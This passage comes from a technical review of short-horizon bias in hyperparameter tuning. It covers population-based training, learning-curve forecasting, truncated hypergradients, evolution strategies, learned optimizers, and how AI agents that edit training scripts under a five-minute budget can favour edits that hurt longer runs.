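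#### Ranking at several frequencies

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider FIRE PBT's assumption quite strong and prefer to measure long-term performance directly. They divide 32 reinforcement-learning agents into four groups of eight. One group ranks its members every 1 million steps, and the others do so every 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively, so a choice that takes longer to improve performance has time to do so in the slower groups.

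Agents also move between groups, under rules that protect the slower groups. A weak agent in a faster group can copy both the weights and the settings of a better agent in a slower group. A weak agent in a slower group copies only the weights of a better agent in a faster group, so a learning rate that the faster group has cut too early does not spread to the slower one.

The researchers tuned the learning rate and an exploration setting for simulated robots learning to move. The table gives the best agent's reward, averaged over the middle-scoring runs from seven seeds. In the random search, 32 agents trained with different settings and no copying between them.

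| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

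PBT beats random search on three of the five tasks at 50 million steps, the simulator's default run length for most of them, but only on Hopper at a billion steps. On Walker2D, PBT gains almost nothing from the additional 950 million steps, while random search more than doubles its reward. Anyone who had compared the two tuners at the default length would have picked the wrong one, so short-horizon bias can affect the choice of tuner as well as the choice of hyperparameters.

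A variant of population-based training (PBT) with a more sophisticated way of proposing new hyperparameters also did worse than random search in the long run, so poor exploration of hyperparameters was not the cause. Copying weights was also part of the problem. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters and let agents copy only weights, PBT could still do worse than 32 independent runs, because repeated copying had filled the population with near-identical agents stuck on the same mediocre solution.

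Ranking less often also helped on its own, but the best interval was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. Doulazmi and colleagues did not compare their method with FIRE PBT, which has no public implementation, so it is unclear which method works better.

### Forecasting the rest of the curve

The methods described so far judge a run by its current score or by how fast it is improving. Learning-curve extrapolation instead predicts where the run will end. In the two-run example, if both curves were known to have the form a + b/t, two points from each would be enough to calculate a and b and choose the correct run at step 2. Real curves are noisy and their form is unknown, so a useful forecast has to include its uncertainty.

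Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a transformer called LC-PFN to make such forecasts. They used up to 10 million artificial curves, each a random mixture of three standard shapes with added noise. Given one run's scores so far, LC-PFN outputs a probability distribution for the score at any later epoch. It takes less than a tenth of a second, over 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, which relied on random sampling. An outer loop can therefore run it after every epoch.

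The stopping rule uses the whole distribution. After T epochs with scores y₁ to y_T, the outer loop computes

P(y_t > y_best | y₁, …, y_T)

for each remaining epoch t, where y_best is the best score of any run so far. It stops the run if this probability is nowhere above 5%. Suppose the best accuracy so far is 80% and the forecast for the final epoch is 76%, with a bell-shaped distribution. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the run has a 16% chance of beating 80% and continues. If it is 2 points, the chance is about 2%, and the run stops unless an earlier epoch looks more promising. An uncertain forecast thus keeps a slow starter alive, whereas successive halving would drop it for its rank alone.

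Adriaensen and colleagues tried the rule on recorded runs from 53 tasks. On 45 of them, it found equally good models two to six times faster than training every run to the end. It failed on all three tasks from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of image classifiers with different architectures. The learning curves in these tasks have an inflection point, which none of the artificial curves had. Simpler stopping rules failed on these tasks too.

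LC-PFN forecasts from scores alone, so it cannot account for a learning-rate decay that has not yet started. Two runs with identical scores so far get the same forecast, even if the learning rate is about to decay in only one of them. The schedule-aware loss laws described earlier avoid this problem by taking the schedule as input.

#### Pausing runs instead of ending them

Freeze-thaw methods pause weak runs and keep their checkpoints, so they can correct an early mistake by resuming a run if new evidence makes it look better. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen et al., 2024) introduces one such method, ifBO. Its forecaster uses the hyperparameters and partial learning curves of all runs so far to predict the score of any configuration, including untried ones, at any later step.

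ifBO then gives one more step of training to the configuration with the highest value of

P(score after h more steps > threshold).

The larger h is, the more it favours slow starters over runs that gain quickly. Since nobody knows the best value, ifBO draws h at random before every step, anywhere from one step to a full run. It also varies the threshold, from just above the best score so far to a tenth of the way from that score to a perfect one. Hyperband's brackets are a similar hedge. When ifBO was tested with other selection rules, including ones that always looked one step ahead or always to the end of the run, none did as consistently well across the benchmarks.

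On two of three benchmark collections, with a budget equal to 20 full runs per task, ifBO beat Hyperband, random search and earlier freeze-thaw methods. On the third it was about level with the best. Its advantage over one rival, which predicts scores with an ensemble of power laws, came more from better estimates of uncertainty than from better predictions. On TaskSet, a collection of text problems, the ensemble's predictions were about as accurate, but it was so confident in its wrong ones that it did far worse on a measure that penalises overconfidence. Overconfident predictions lead a search to pause good runs and leave them paused.

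*Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) adds a penalty for the compute already used, so that the whole search can end when further gains don't justify the compute they require.

### How often early scores mislead

In *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Egelé, Guyon and colleagues (2023) found that a much cruder method often works just as well. They trained 200 random configurations for one epoch each, then trained the best three for the full 100 epochs and took the winner. This used 500 epochs instead of the 20,000 needed to train all 200 fully, and the final error was similar on four small tabular problems (those with data in rows and columns). Successive halving, Hyperband and curve extrapolation did about equally well but used at least four times as much training.

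The reason was visible in the curves, where good and bad configurations separated within the first epoch. The researchers name short-horizon bias and expected their method to do badly wherever the bias was strong. Their design also limits the bias, since it needs only one good configuration to rank among the top three of 200 after the first epoch, and it chooses between those three using full-length runs.

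The method did less well on some tasks in LCBench, a collection of small networks trained on 35 tabular datasets for up to 50 epochs. These are the final test losses for six of them:

| Dataset | One epoch, then best three | Successive halving | Every run to 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| airlines | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fashion MNIST | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| phoneme | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| connect 4 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
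| car | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| segment | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.38 |

On 16 of the 35 datasets, the one-epoch method came within 0.01 of training every run fully, but on eight it was worse by 0.05 or more. On most of those eight, successive halving closed most of the gap while using less than a tenth of the full amount of training. Stopping weak runs at a few later points as well therefore reduces the risk of a large loss with little extra training, even where one epoch is usually enough.

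Egelé and colleagues conclude that the standard benchmarks are too easy and call for harder ones. Their four tabular problems included a choice between a constant learning rate and a cosine schedule. If the cosine spans all 100 epochs, it lowers the rate by less than a thousandth during the first one, so a comparison after that epoch can hardly distinguish the two. Success on these problems is therefore little evidence that one epoch is enough for choosing a schedule.

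*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) calls a learning curve well-behaved if it always improves and does so with diminishing returns. On 72 curated tabular datasets, about 14% of the curves significantly violated at least one of these conditions. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for simple neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Standardising the input data largely fixed the problem for the neural networks.

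These curves show error against the amount of training data, with a new model trained at each size, so the 14% does not apply to curves that follow a single run. It also does not measure how often curves cross, since well-behaved curves such as 3.0 + 1/t and 2.5 + 2/t can cross too. Badly behaved curves are mainly a problem for forecasting, where the typical error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on curves that did not always improve.

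To test the effect of crossings separately, Yan and colleagues ran successive halving on five learning algorithms whose learning curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. It almost always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up in the first group. It did so less often in the second, and its regret was larger.

Stopping weak runs early works well when a wide random search contains many configurations that are bad from the start, as with the small image classifiers and most of the tabular problems. It works badly when the remaining candidates are all reasonable and differ in how much early progress they give up for later progress, as with learning-rate schedules on ImageNet and long reinforcement-learning runs. A single search can move from the first situation to the second as it discards the obvious failures.

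### Tests on language models

Most of these results come from networks far smaller than current language models, and Rakotoarison and colleagues say that reaching the efficiency needed for language-model pretraining remains a challenge. The first evidence from language models is mixed. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) reports that searches mixing short and long trials underperformed in its experiments. It attributes this to their statistical model, a Gaussian process, which is often too simple to capture how short-run results relate to long-run ones. It also criticises the common assumption that performance always improves with more training, which fails once a model begins to overfit.

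*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* extends the mixed approach. Its search chooses a configuration together with a training length, runs it on a small model from the same family as the target, and stops unpromising runs early. These measures save compute, but when a configuration loses, the result doesn't show whether the short run or the small model was the cause.

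*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the preference-tuning study discussed in the previous section, provides a way to measure such mistakes. It replays recorded training runs to compare random search, two methods that learn from completed trials, and two that stop runs early. The two early-stopping methods are a parallel version of successive halving and a version of Hyperband that learns which configurations to propose. All five methods get the same budget of training time. Because the records include what happened after the point where a method would have stopped a run, they can show which good configurations stopping early would discard.

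## Learning hyperparameters and optimizers by gradient

A search method gets only a score from each inner training run. Gradient-based methods also compute how slightly different hyperparameters would have changed that score, so a single run can improve many settings at once. But the calculation has to follow every training step, and this is so demanding that most people include only some of the steps, which brings back short-horizon bias.

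### Differentiating an inner run

Unrolling a run means treating all its steps as one long formula from the hyperparameters to the final loss. Take plain gradient descent with a single learning rate α, and let z_t be the derivative of the weights after t steps with respect to α. It describes how the weights would have differed if α had been slightly higher from the start. The initial weights do not depend on α, so z₀ = 0. Differentiating the update θ_(t+1) = θ_t − αg_t gives

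z_(t+1) = (I − αM_t) z_t − g_t,

where I is the identity matrix and M_t, the Hessian, is the matrix of curvatures of the loss at step t. The term −g_t is the direct effect of the learning rate on the current step. The other term carries forward the effect of all earlier steps, which the curvature shrinks or enlarges. At the end of the run, the derivative of the final loss is g_T · z_T.

For a run of one step, this derivative is −g₁ · g₀. If the two gradients point in similar directions, it is negative, so a slightly higher learning rate would have given a lower loss.

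This forward recurrence runs alongside training and needs a separate z for each hyperparameter. The more common reverse mode starts after the run ends and works back from the final loss to the first step. One backward pass gives the derivatives for any number of hyperparameters, but the program must keep a record of every step.

### Why people truncate the calculation

The record of training steps that reverse-mode differentiation needs soon fills the memory. Micaelli and Storkey (2020) estimate in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* that reverse mode can cover only about 10 training steps of a large network on one graphics processor, while training on CIFAR-10 takes about 10,000.

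The derivative can also explode. In any direction where 1 − αh is below −1 or above 1, the recurrence enlarges z at every step. A growth factor of 1.01 per step compounds to about 21,000 after 1,000 steps and about 10⁴³ after 10,000.

In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) trained a small network for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, using the same random seed. The runs began almost identically but ended with very different weights. When such small changes matter this much, the final loss is a jagged function of the learning rate, and even its exact slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a change large enough to be useful.

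Unrolling the complete training run yields only one update of the hyperparameters. Most tuners therefore use truncation, which means cutting the run into windows of K steps, differentiating within each window, and updating the hyperparameters after each one.

### How truncation biases the gradient

Stopping every inner run after H steps gives the exact gradient of J_H, which is the wrong meta-objective. Truncating the gradient calculation can do harm even when the meta-objective is right. The run may continue to T and every loss may count, but the calculation resets z to zero at the start of each window, so it omits the learning rate's earlier effect on the weights.

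The two-direction example of the noisy quadratic model shows how much this matters. Suppose the tuner wants to minimise the average excess loss over 1,000 steps, and the current learning rate is a constant 0.1. Adding up the gradients from all the windows gives:

| Window length K (steps) | Gradient with respect to the learning rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 |
| 10 | +0.13 |
| 100 | +0.03 |
| 1,000 (no truncation) | −1.23 |

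The tuner lowers the learning rate when the gradient is positive. The true gradient is strongly negative, but most of the benefit of a higher rate arrives many steps later, in windows where the reset has removed it from the calculation. Even with windows of 100 steps, the computed gradient has the wrong sign.

Metz and colleagues found the same error when they tuned Adam's learning rate for a small network on MNIST. Each run had 10,000 steps, and the starting rate of 0.001 was already close to the best. Tuning with short windows lowered the rate and made the loss worse, while windows of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the rate and improved the loss. The summed gradients from short windows were negatively correlated with the true gradient.

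### Drawing the horizon at random

Truncation bias can be exchanged for noise. Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the gradients at longer and longer horizons, ending with the complete run. The last of them equals

G₁ + (G₂ − G₁) + (G₃ − G₂) + …

Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, draw one term of this sum at random and divide it by the probability of drawing it. The average over many draws is the gradient for the complete run. Here is an invented example with three horizons:

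| Horizon (steps) | Gradient | Term in the sum | Probability | Estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 1,000 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −6.0 |

The estimates average −0.4, the correct gradient, and a draw takes 127 steps on average instead of 1,000. But the estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.1, five times the size of the gradient, so the tuner needs many draws or very small updates.

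The exchange is worthwhile if the terms shrink quickly. For convex problems, Beatson and Adams prove that the average computation and the noise stay bounded however long the run is, if the nth term shrinks faster than n^−1.5. Short-horizon bias is worst when the gradient keeps changing at long horizons, which is also when these estimates are noisiest.

Their experiments gave mixed results. One used a slightly modified version of Wu and colleagues' task of fitting a decay schedule on MNIST. The random estimates converged faster than any fixed truncation, and the truncated tuners appeared to settle on biased values. The full gradient reached a slightly lower loss but took much longer. Another variant, which adds terms until a random stopping point, converged very poorly.

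They also used the method to train a text model with 5.9 million parameters, where the loop ran over the sequence of text instead of a training run. The method helped a little early on, but then their automatic procedure for choosing the probabilities went back to the full 257-step calculation.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient without differentiation. They randomly perturb the hyperparameters, train with each perturbed version, and use the resulting losses to estimate which direction lowers the loss. This averages the loss over nearby settings, which smooths a jagged loss surface. But the method still has the same truncation bias when it is applied to one window of training at a time.

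Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, remove the bias by keeping a running total. Let λ be the hyperparameters and σ the standard deviation of the perturbations. The outer loop starts N copies of the inner run, each with a total ξ of zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a perturbation ε for each copy, in pairs of opposite sign.
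2. Train each copy for K more steps with λ + ε, and record its loss L over those steps.
3. Add ε to that copy's total ξ.
4. Estimate the gradient as (1/(Nσ²)) Σ ξL, summing over the copies, and move λ downhill.
5. Continue each copy from where it stopped. When the run reaches its full length, start again with new copies and totals of zero.

Ordinary evolution strategies use only the newest ε in step 4. Suppose the loss in the second window falls by 3 for each unit added to λ during the first window and rises by 1 for each unit added during the second. Raising λ by one unit in both windows then changes that loss by −2. Multiplying by the newest perturbation gives +1 on average, which has the wrong sign, while multiplying by the sum of both perturbations gives the correct average of −3 + 1 = −2.

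The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed loss as long as λ stays fixed. In practice λ changes during the run, so the current weights partly reflect its earlier values, and the updates to λ must be small to limit this error.

The method also needs memory and computation for N copies, and the totals add noise. When Vicol and colleagues split a text sequence into more and more windows, the variance first fell and then grew in proportion to the number of windows. For differentiable losses, adding the exact gradient from the latest window cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

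On MNIST, Vicol and colleagues tuned the same kind of decay schedule as Wu and colleagues for 5,000-step runs, using windows of 10 and 100 steps. Ordinary evolution strategies settled on poor schedules, while persistent evolution strategies found the region of good schedules. The persistent method also worked when the meta-objective was validation accuracy, which has no useful derivative. In another test, it tuned 29 hyperparameters at once, including layer sizes, and beat random search with less computation.

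### Forward mode with shared hyperparameters

Micaelli and Storkey avoid truncation by carrying the forward recurrence through the whole training run. The memory this requires depends on the number of weights and hyperparameters but not on the number of steps.

The remaining problem is noise. If every step has its own learning rate, each derivative varies greatly with the initial weights and the order of the data. Micaelli and Storkey therefore use one rate for W consecutive steps, which averages W noisy derivatives. If their errors are independent with variance s², and the true derivative changes by at most δ from one step to the next, the mean squared error is at most

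s²/W + δ²(W² − 1)/12.

With s² = 1 and δ = 0.01, this bound falls from 1 without sharing to 0.04 at W = 39, then rises to 0.09 at W = 100 because too much sharing averages derivatives that really differ.

On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a one-step horizon led to learning rates that were too low. Differentiating through the whole run with a separate learning rate for each step led to rates that were far too high. When each rate was shared over about 50 steps, the same calculation found a schedule that beat a standard cosine schedule.

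The main comparison tuned a 16-layer image classifier for 50 epochs of CIFAR-10, or about 10,000 steps. The hyperparameters were seven learning rates, used one after another, plus momentum and weight decay. Micaelli and Storkey measured how long each method took to match the test accuracy of the best settings they knew, which came from a large grid search:

| Method | Time to match the best known settings |
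|---|---|
| Forward mode with sharing | 3 hours |
| BOHB (Hyperband with learned proposals) | 60 hours |
| Random search, Bayesian optimization, Hyperband | not within 100 hours |

Hypergradient descent, which adjusts the learning rate at every step with a one-step horizon, converged about as fast as forward mode, but its final test accuracy was roughly 10 percentage points lower.

The twentyfold advantage over BOHB depends partly on the search space. Each learning rate could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a negative rate moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss. If a method draws seven rates uniformly at random from that range, all seven are positive in only 1 of 128 draws on average. Narrower ranges would help the search methods more than the gradient method, which can follow the gradient away from negative rates.

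Forward mode also needs more memory and computation for each additional hyperparameter. For this small classifier, a processor with 12 gigabytes of memory could handle about 1,000 hyperparameters. A model with a billion weights would require storing at least another billion numbers for each hyperparameter. Every update of the hyperparameters takes a complete training run, so the method is no use when the target run is too expensive to repeat.

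### Approximating a longer horizon

Other methods accept some bias to avoid unrolling the whole run. *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* (2021) updates many hyperparameters during training. Its method approximates the second-order term, which is the part of the gradient that reflects how hyperparameters affect the loss through the weights. It does this by distillation, training a simpler calculation to match the exact one. This restores some of the long-range influence that truncation discards, but its accuracy is limited by how closely the two calculations match. In the paper's experiments on meta-learning problems, the method converged faster and generalised better than the alternatives.

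*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) introduced bootstrapped targets, which replace the loss at the end of the window with a goal further ahead. For example, after a window of 10 steps, the program can continue training for another 100 and treat the result as a fixed target. It then adjusts the hyperparameters so that the first 10 steps would have ended closer to that target. The program differentiates through only those 10 steps, even though the target reflects all 110.

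The method saves memory but still computes the extra steps. Its horizon ends at the target, which the current hyperparameters help produce, so a poor learning rate can lead to a poor target. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that the method improves performance under certain conditions, and they set a record on Atari games for agents that learn without a model of the game.

Amortized proximal optimization, the penalised one-step method described earlier, does not estimate later losses at all. Bae and colleagues derive the best preconditioner for a simplified version of its objective:

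P = (λ₁G + λ₂I)⁻¹.

G measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the network's predictions. λ₁ is the strength of the penalty on changing the predictions, and λ₂ is that for the weights. If G equals the curvature in the two-direction example, with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 0.01, one noise-free step removes 50% of the distance to the optimum in the steep direction and 33% in the shallow one. With a shared learning rate of 0.5, the step removes 50% and 0.5%, respectively.

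This evens out progress between the directions. But the formula includes neither the strength of the noise nor the number of steps left, so it cannot determine when to decay the learning rate. The timing has to come from changing the penalties or from a separate schedule.

### Discounting future losses

Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton (2024), in *MetaOptimize*, adjust the learning rate during a single run to minimise a weighted sum of all future losses:

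(1 − γ) (L_(t+1) + γL_(t+2) + γ²L_(t+3) + …).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights fall. The effective window is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which contains roughly 63% of the total weight:

| γ | Effective window | Weight of a loss 1,000 steps later, relative to the next loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 |

With γ = 0, only the next loss counts, and the method reduces to hypergradient descent.

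Future losses are not yet available when the tuner has to act. MetaOptimize therefore looks backwards, using each new loss to work out how earlier changes in the learning rate affected it. A version of the forward recurrence keeps track of these effects. The exact version involves the curvature matrix, but the experiments used a cheaper one without it:

trace_new = γ(1 − κα) · trace + latest change in the weights,

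where κ is the weight decay. The tuner raises the learning rate when the current gradient shows that moving further along the trace would lower the loss, and otherwise reduces it.

All the main experiments used γ = 1, which makes the nominal window infinite. With no weight decay, the trace is the total movement of the weights since the start. This differs from the true gradient over an infinite horizon because, in the exact recurrence, curvature also changes the effect of each old step. In preliminary tests, Sharifnassab and colleagues found little difference between values of γ from 0.999 upwards and worse results below that. This suggests that a window much shorter than 1,000 steps hurts performance on such tasks.

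The method was tested on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, and on a 15-million-parameter language model trained on short children's stories. On the language model, the method beat tuned fixed learning rates and four other automatic methods, but a tuned cosine schedule did better within 30,000 steps. Each step took 13% longer than with fixed-rate AdamW on the language model and 44% longer on ImageNet. This overhead is small compared with the time repeated trials take, because the tuner needs only one training run.

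### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer replaces the formula for a training step with a small neural network. The network takes inputs such as the current gradient and running averages of past gradients, and outputs the change to the weights. Its parameters are the hyperparameters of the inner run, and the outer loop learns them by training many models, a process called meta-training. The network can learn to take tiny steps, just as a tuner can cut the learning rate, so it is exposed to the same bias.

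Metz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer of about 1,000 parameters on convolutional networks with 20,000 parameters each. Over 5,000 updates to the optimizer, they lengthened the window from 50 training steps to 10,000. They smoothed the meta-objective with random perturbations and estimated its gradient both by differentiation and by evolution strategies, giving more weight to the less noisy estimate. This weighting was essential with long windows, where the variances of the two estimates could differ by twenty orders of magnitude.

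Fixed windows of 10 or 100 steps gave poor results, and results with fixed windows of 1,000 steps varied widely between attempts. The optimizer meta-trained with a growing window beat Adam on most of 100 test tasks, even after a search over Adam's settings, learning-rate decay and regularization. These tasks used the same architecture and run length as meta-training but different image classes.

VeLO applied the approach at a much larger scale. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), its meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months in four phases. The tasks included image classifiers, autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data), recurrent networks and transformers. The meta-objective was training loss.

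VeLO requires the total number of steps before a run begins and uses it to estimate how much training is left. It can therefore learn when to start reducing noise, but the user has to know the target horizon in advance, as with an ordinary decay schedule.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) compared their learned optimizer, VeLO, with Adam at a tuned learning rate. On more than 14% of the tasks, Adam needed over 160,000 steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. Because the comparison uses VeLO's loss at 10,000 steps, it does not show how VeLO performs in much longer runs.

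#### Running far beyond the training length

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, tested a learned optimizer at more than 1,500 times its training length. It combines averages of past gradients from different periods, and a network of 37,389 parameters decides how much weight each average gets. Meta-training used 160-step runs of tiny networks and took less than one GPU-hour. The researchers then used it for 250,000 steps on two small language models, with 4.4 and 6.9 million parameters. The table shows the final validation losses:

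| Model | Learned optimizer for all weights | Learned optimizer, with Adam for the input and output layers | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 3.544 | 3.404 | 3.736 |
| GPT-Tiny | 4.199 | 4.185 | 4.185 |

The optimizer stayed stable and roughly matched or beat Adam, so a short training length does not always cause failure in long runs. But Adam used a constant learning rate of 0.001, and learning-rate decay matters more in longer runs. The BERT-Tiny result for all weights also varied between seeds by about as much as its lead over Adam. In a 100,000-step test on BERT-Base, a larger model with 110 million parameters, both methods ended at 7.410. Even BERT-Tiny reaches about 3.5, so probably neither method trained the larger model properly.

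Other learned optimizers do fail late in long runs. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) attribute this to starting every inner run of meta-training from random weights. The optimizer therefore gets plenty of training on the early steps but little on the late ones, where errors have built up.

One remedy is a resume buffer. After each stretch of meta-training, the program saves the state with the lowest loss, just before progress stalled or reversed. The next stretch starts from a saved state with probability 0.8 and from random weights otherwise. Persistent evolution strategies estimate the gradient, and the saved state includes their running totals, so resuming adds no new truncation bias.

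Used alone, the buffer made meta-training unstable, because it exposed an untrained optimizer to the hardest part of the run. Huang and colleagues therefore begin by having the optimizer imitate AdamW or Muon, then gradually switch to minimising the loss. They tested this on two designs: a simple network that treats each weight separately, and Celo2, a recent learned optimizer that also works with whole matrices. All the meta-training used one-layer networks on tiny images and took less than seven GPU-hours per optimizer. These are the ImageNet accuracies after 50,000 steps:

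| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple design | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple design, with gradually longer runs and imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| Simple design, with resume buffer and imitation | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, with resume buffer and imitation | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The simple design gained up to 43 percentage points, while Celo2 gained less than one. The longer horizon doesn't account for all of the gain, since imitation alone brought a large improvement in a separate test on a language model with 30 million parameters. Adding the buffer improved results further, and the buffer's advantage grew late in training, as one would expect if it corrects short-horizon bias.

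On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, the improved Celo2 reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW and Muon. But the researchers had used the 124-million-parameter task to choose the resume probability, so the result on that task is not an independent test. At 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the improved Celo2 beat the original, but Muon did best.

In all these tests, the learned optimizers also had a cosine schedule and a tuned learning rate. Celo2 also normalizes its updates to weight matrices, so the schedule largely determines the step size. The experiments therefore do not show that a learned optimizer can reduce its step size at the right time without a schedule. When Choi and colleagues ran Celo2 with its recommended settings and no tuning for the task, its loss on BERT-Tiny was 5.16, compared with 3.78 for Adam.

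### The scale of the evidence

The largest experiments for each correction differ widely in scale:

| Correction | Largest test |
|---|---|
| Randomized telescoping sums | A text model with 5.9 million parameters, unrolled over 257 positions in the text |
| Persistent evolution strategies, tuning hyperparameters | A small MNIST network, 5,000 steps |
| Forward mode with sharing | A small CIFAR-10 classifier, about 10,000 steps |
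| Discounted future losses | ResNet-18 on ImageNet; a language model with 15 million parameters, 30,000 steps |
| Resume buffer with imitation | A language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens |

The methods that remove truncation bias most completely have been directly tested at the smallest scales. Persistent evolution strategies helped produce the optimizer used at 1.3 billion parameters, but they estimated gradients only on the tiny networks used for meta-training. At the larger scale, a person still chose the learning rate and its schedule, settings that short horizons are known to distort.

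## AI agents that edit training code and keep what scores better

An AI agent that edits the training script can change anything in the file, including the learning rate and its schedule, the architecture and the batch size. Such agents usually work in a keep-or-revert loop, in which they edit the code, train the model briefly, and keep the edit if the score improves or undo it if not.

### One file, one score, five minutes

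A well-known loop of this kind is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small open-source project with three main files. The agent edits only the first, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It must not change the second, which prepares the data and computes the score. The third contains the agent's instructions in plain English, and the user steers the research by rewriting them.

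Each trial trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor, not counting start-up. That allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Lower is better. Unlike the loss per token, this score stays comparable when the agent changes the vocabulary.

In the announcement, quoted by Garry's List, Karpathy says the agent adds a commit (a saved change to the code) whenever it finds better settings. Each edit therefore starts from the best script so far.

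Karpathy says that fixing the training time at five minutes keeps trials comparable whatever the agent changes, and lets the search find the best model the user's machine can train in that time. Someone who wants a model trained for five minutes faces no short-horizon bias, because the evaluation horizon and the target horizon are the same. The bias arises when someone uses the edits in a longer run.

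### What a fixed clock rewards

The formula for horizon regret counts the length of a run in steps, but autoresearch fixes the number of seconds. If one step of script c takes s(c) seconds, a trial of B seconds has B/s(c) steps, and the agent minimises the loss after that many steps:

J_H(c), with H = B/s(c).

An edit can therefore improve the score by making each step more useful or by fitting in more steps. Extra steps help most at the start of training, when the loss falls fastest. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 + 10/√N after N steps and a large one 2.8 + 10/√N, but each step of the large model takes twice as long:

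| Model | Steps in 5 minutes | Loss | Steps in 2 hours | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 3.71 | 4,800 | 3.14 |
| Large | 100 | 3.80 | 2,400 | 3.00 |

The agent would reject the large model, although it is better in any run longer than about 11 minutes. On slower hardware, the large model takes longer to overtake the smaller one.

Similar reasoning suggests other edits that a five-minute trial could wrongly favour. The entries in this table are inferences, partly from results in earlier sections, and not observations of agents:

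| Edit | Advantage in a short trial | Cost in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | More steps in the same time | A higher loss that more training cannot remove |
| Smaller batch | More updates in the same time | Noisier updates, which matter most near the end |
| Less regularization | Faster fitting of the data | Overfitting once the data repeats |
| Shorter warmup | The full learning rate sooner | Errors that take a long time to remove |

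The effect on learning-rate decay is harder to predict. Wu and colleagues' greedy tuners cut the rate too early because they evaluated runs that were still in progress. In autoresearch, the decay normally takes up a set share of the trial, so each trial is a complete short run. The loss law of Tissue and colleagues suggests that such runs understate the benefit of decay.

However, the agent can rewrite the schedule. If it makes the learning rate reach zero at step 500 instead of at the end of the run, the decay will come too early in a longer run, and the model will stop learning at step 500.

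### Short and long runs of the same recipes

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) tested several of these predictions on a version of the autoresearch training script. No AI agent chose the settings. The main experiment trained 16 planned combinations of five settings, each with a low and a high value, to separate the effect of each setting from the others. The table shows how much raising each setting changed the bits per byte, where a positive number means a worse score.

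| Setting | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, from 262,144 to 524,288 tokens | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| Depth, from 6 to 8 layers | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
| Ratio of width to depth, from 48 to 72 | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Learning rate of the weight matrices, from 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Share of the run spent on decay, from 25% to 50% | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

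The two-minute figures come from one run per combination and the others from five. Larger batches and larger models do badly in short runs, as predicted, but the penalty shrinks quickly as runs get longer. The advantage of the higher learning rate also shrinks, which fits the finding that complete short runs favour high peak learning rates. The effect of a longer decay is indistinguishable from zero at five and ten minutes, so the two-minute penalty may be noise.

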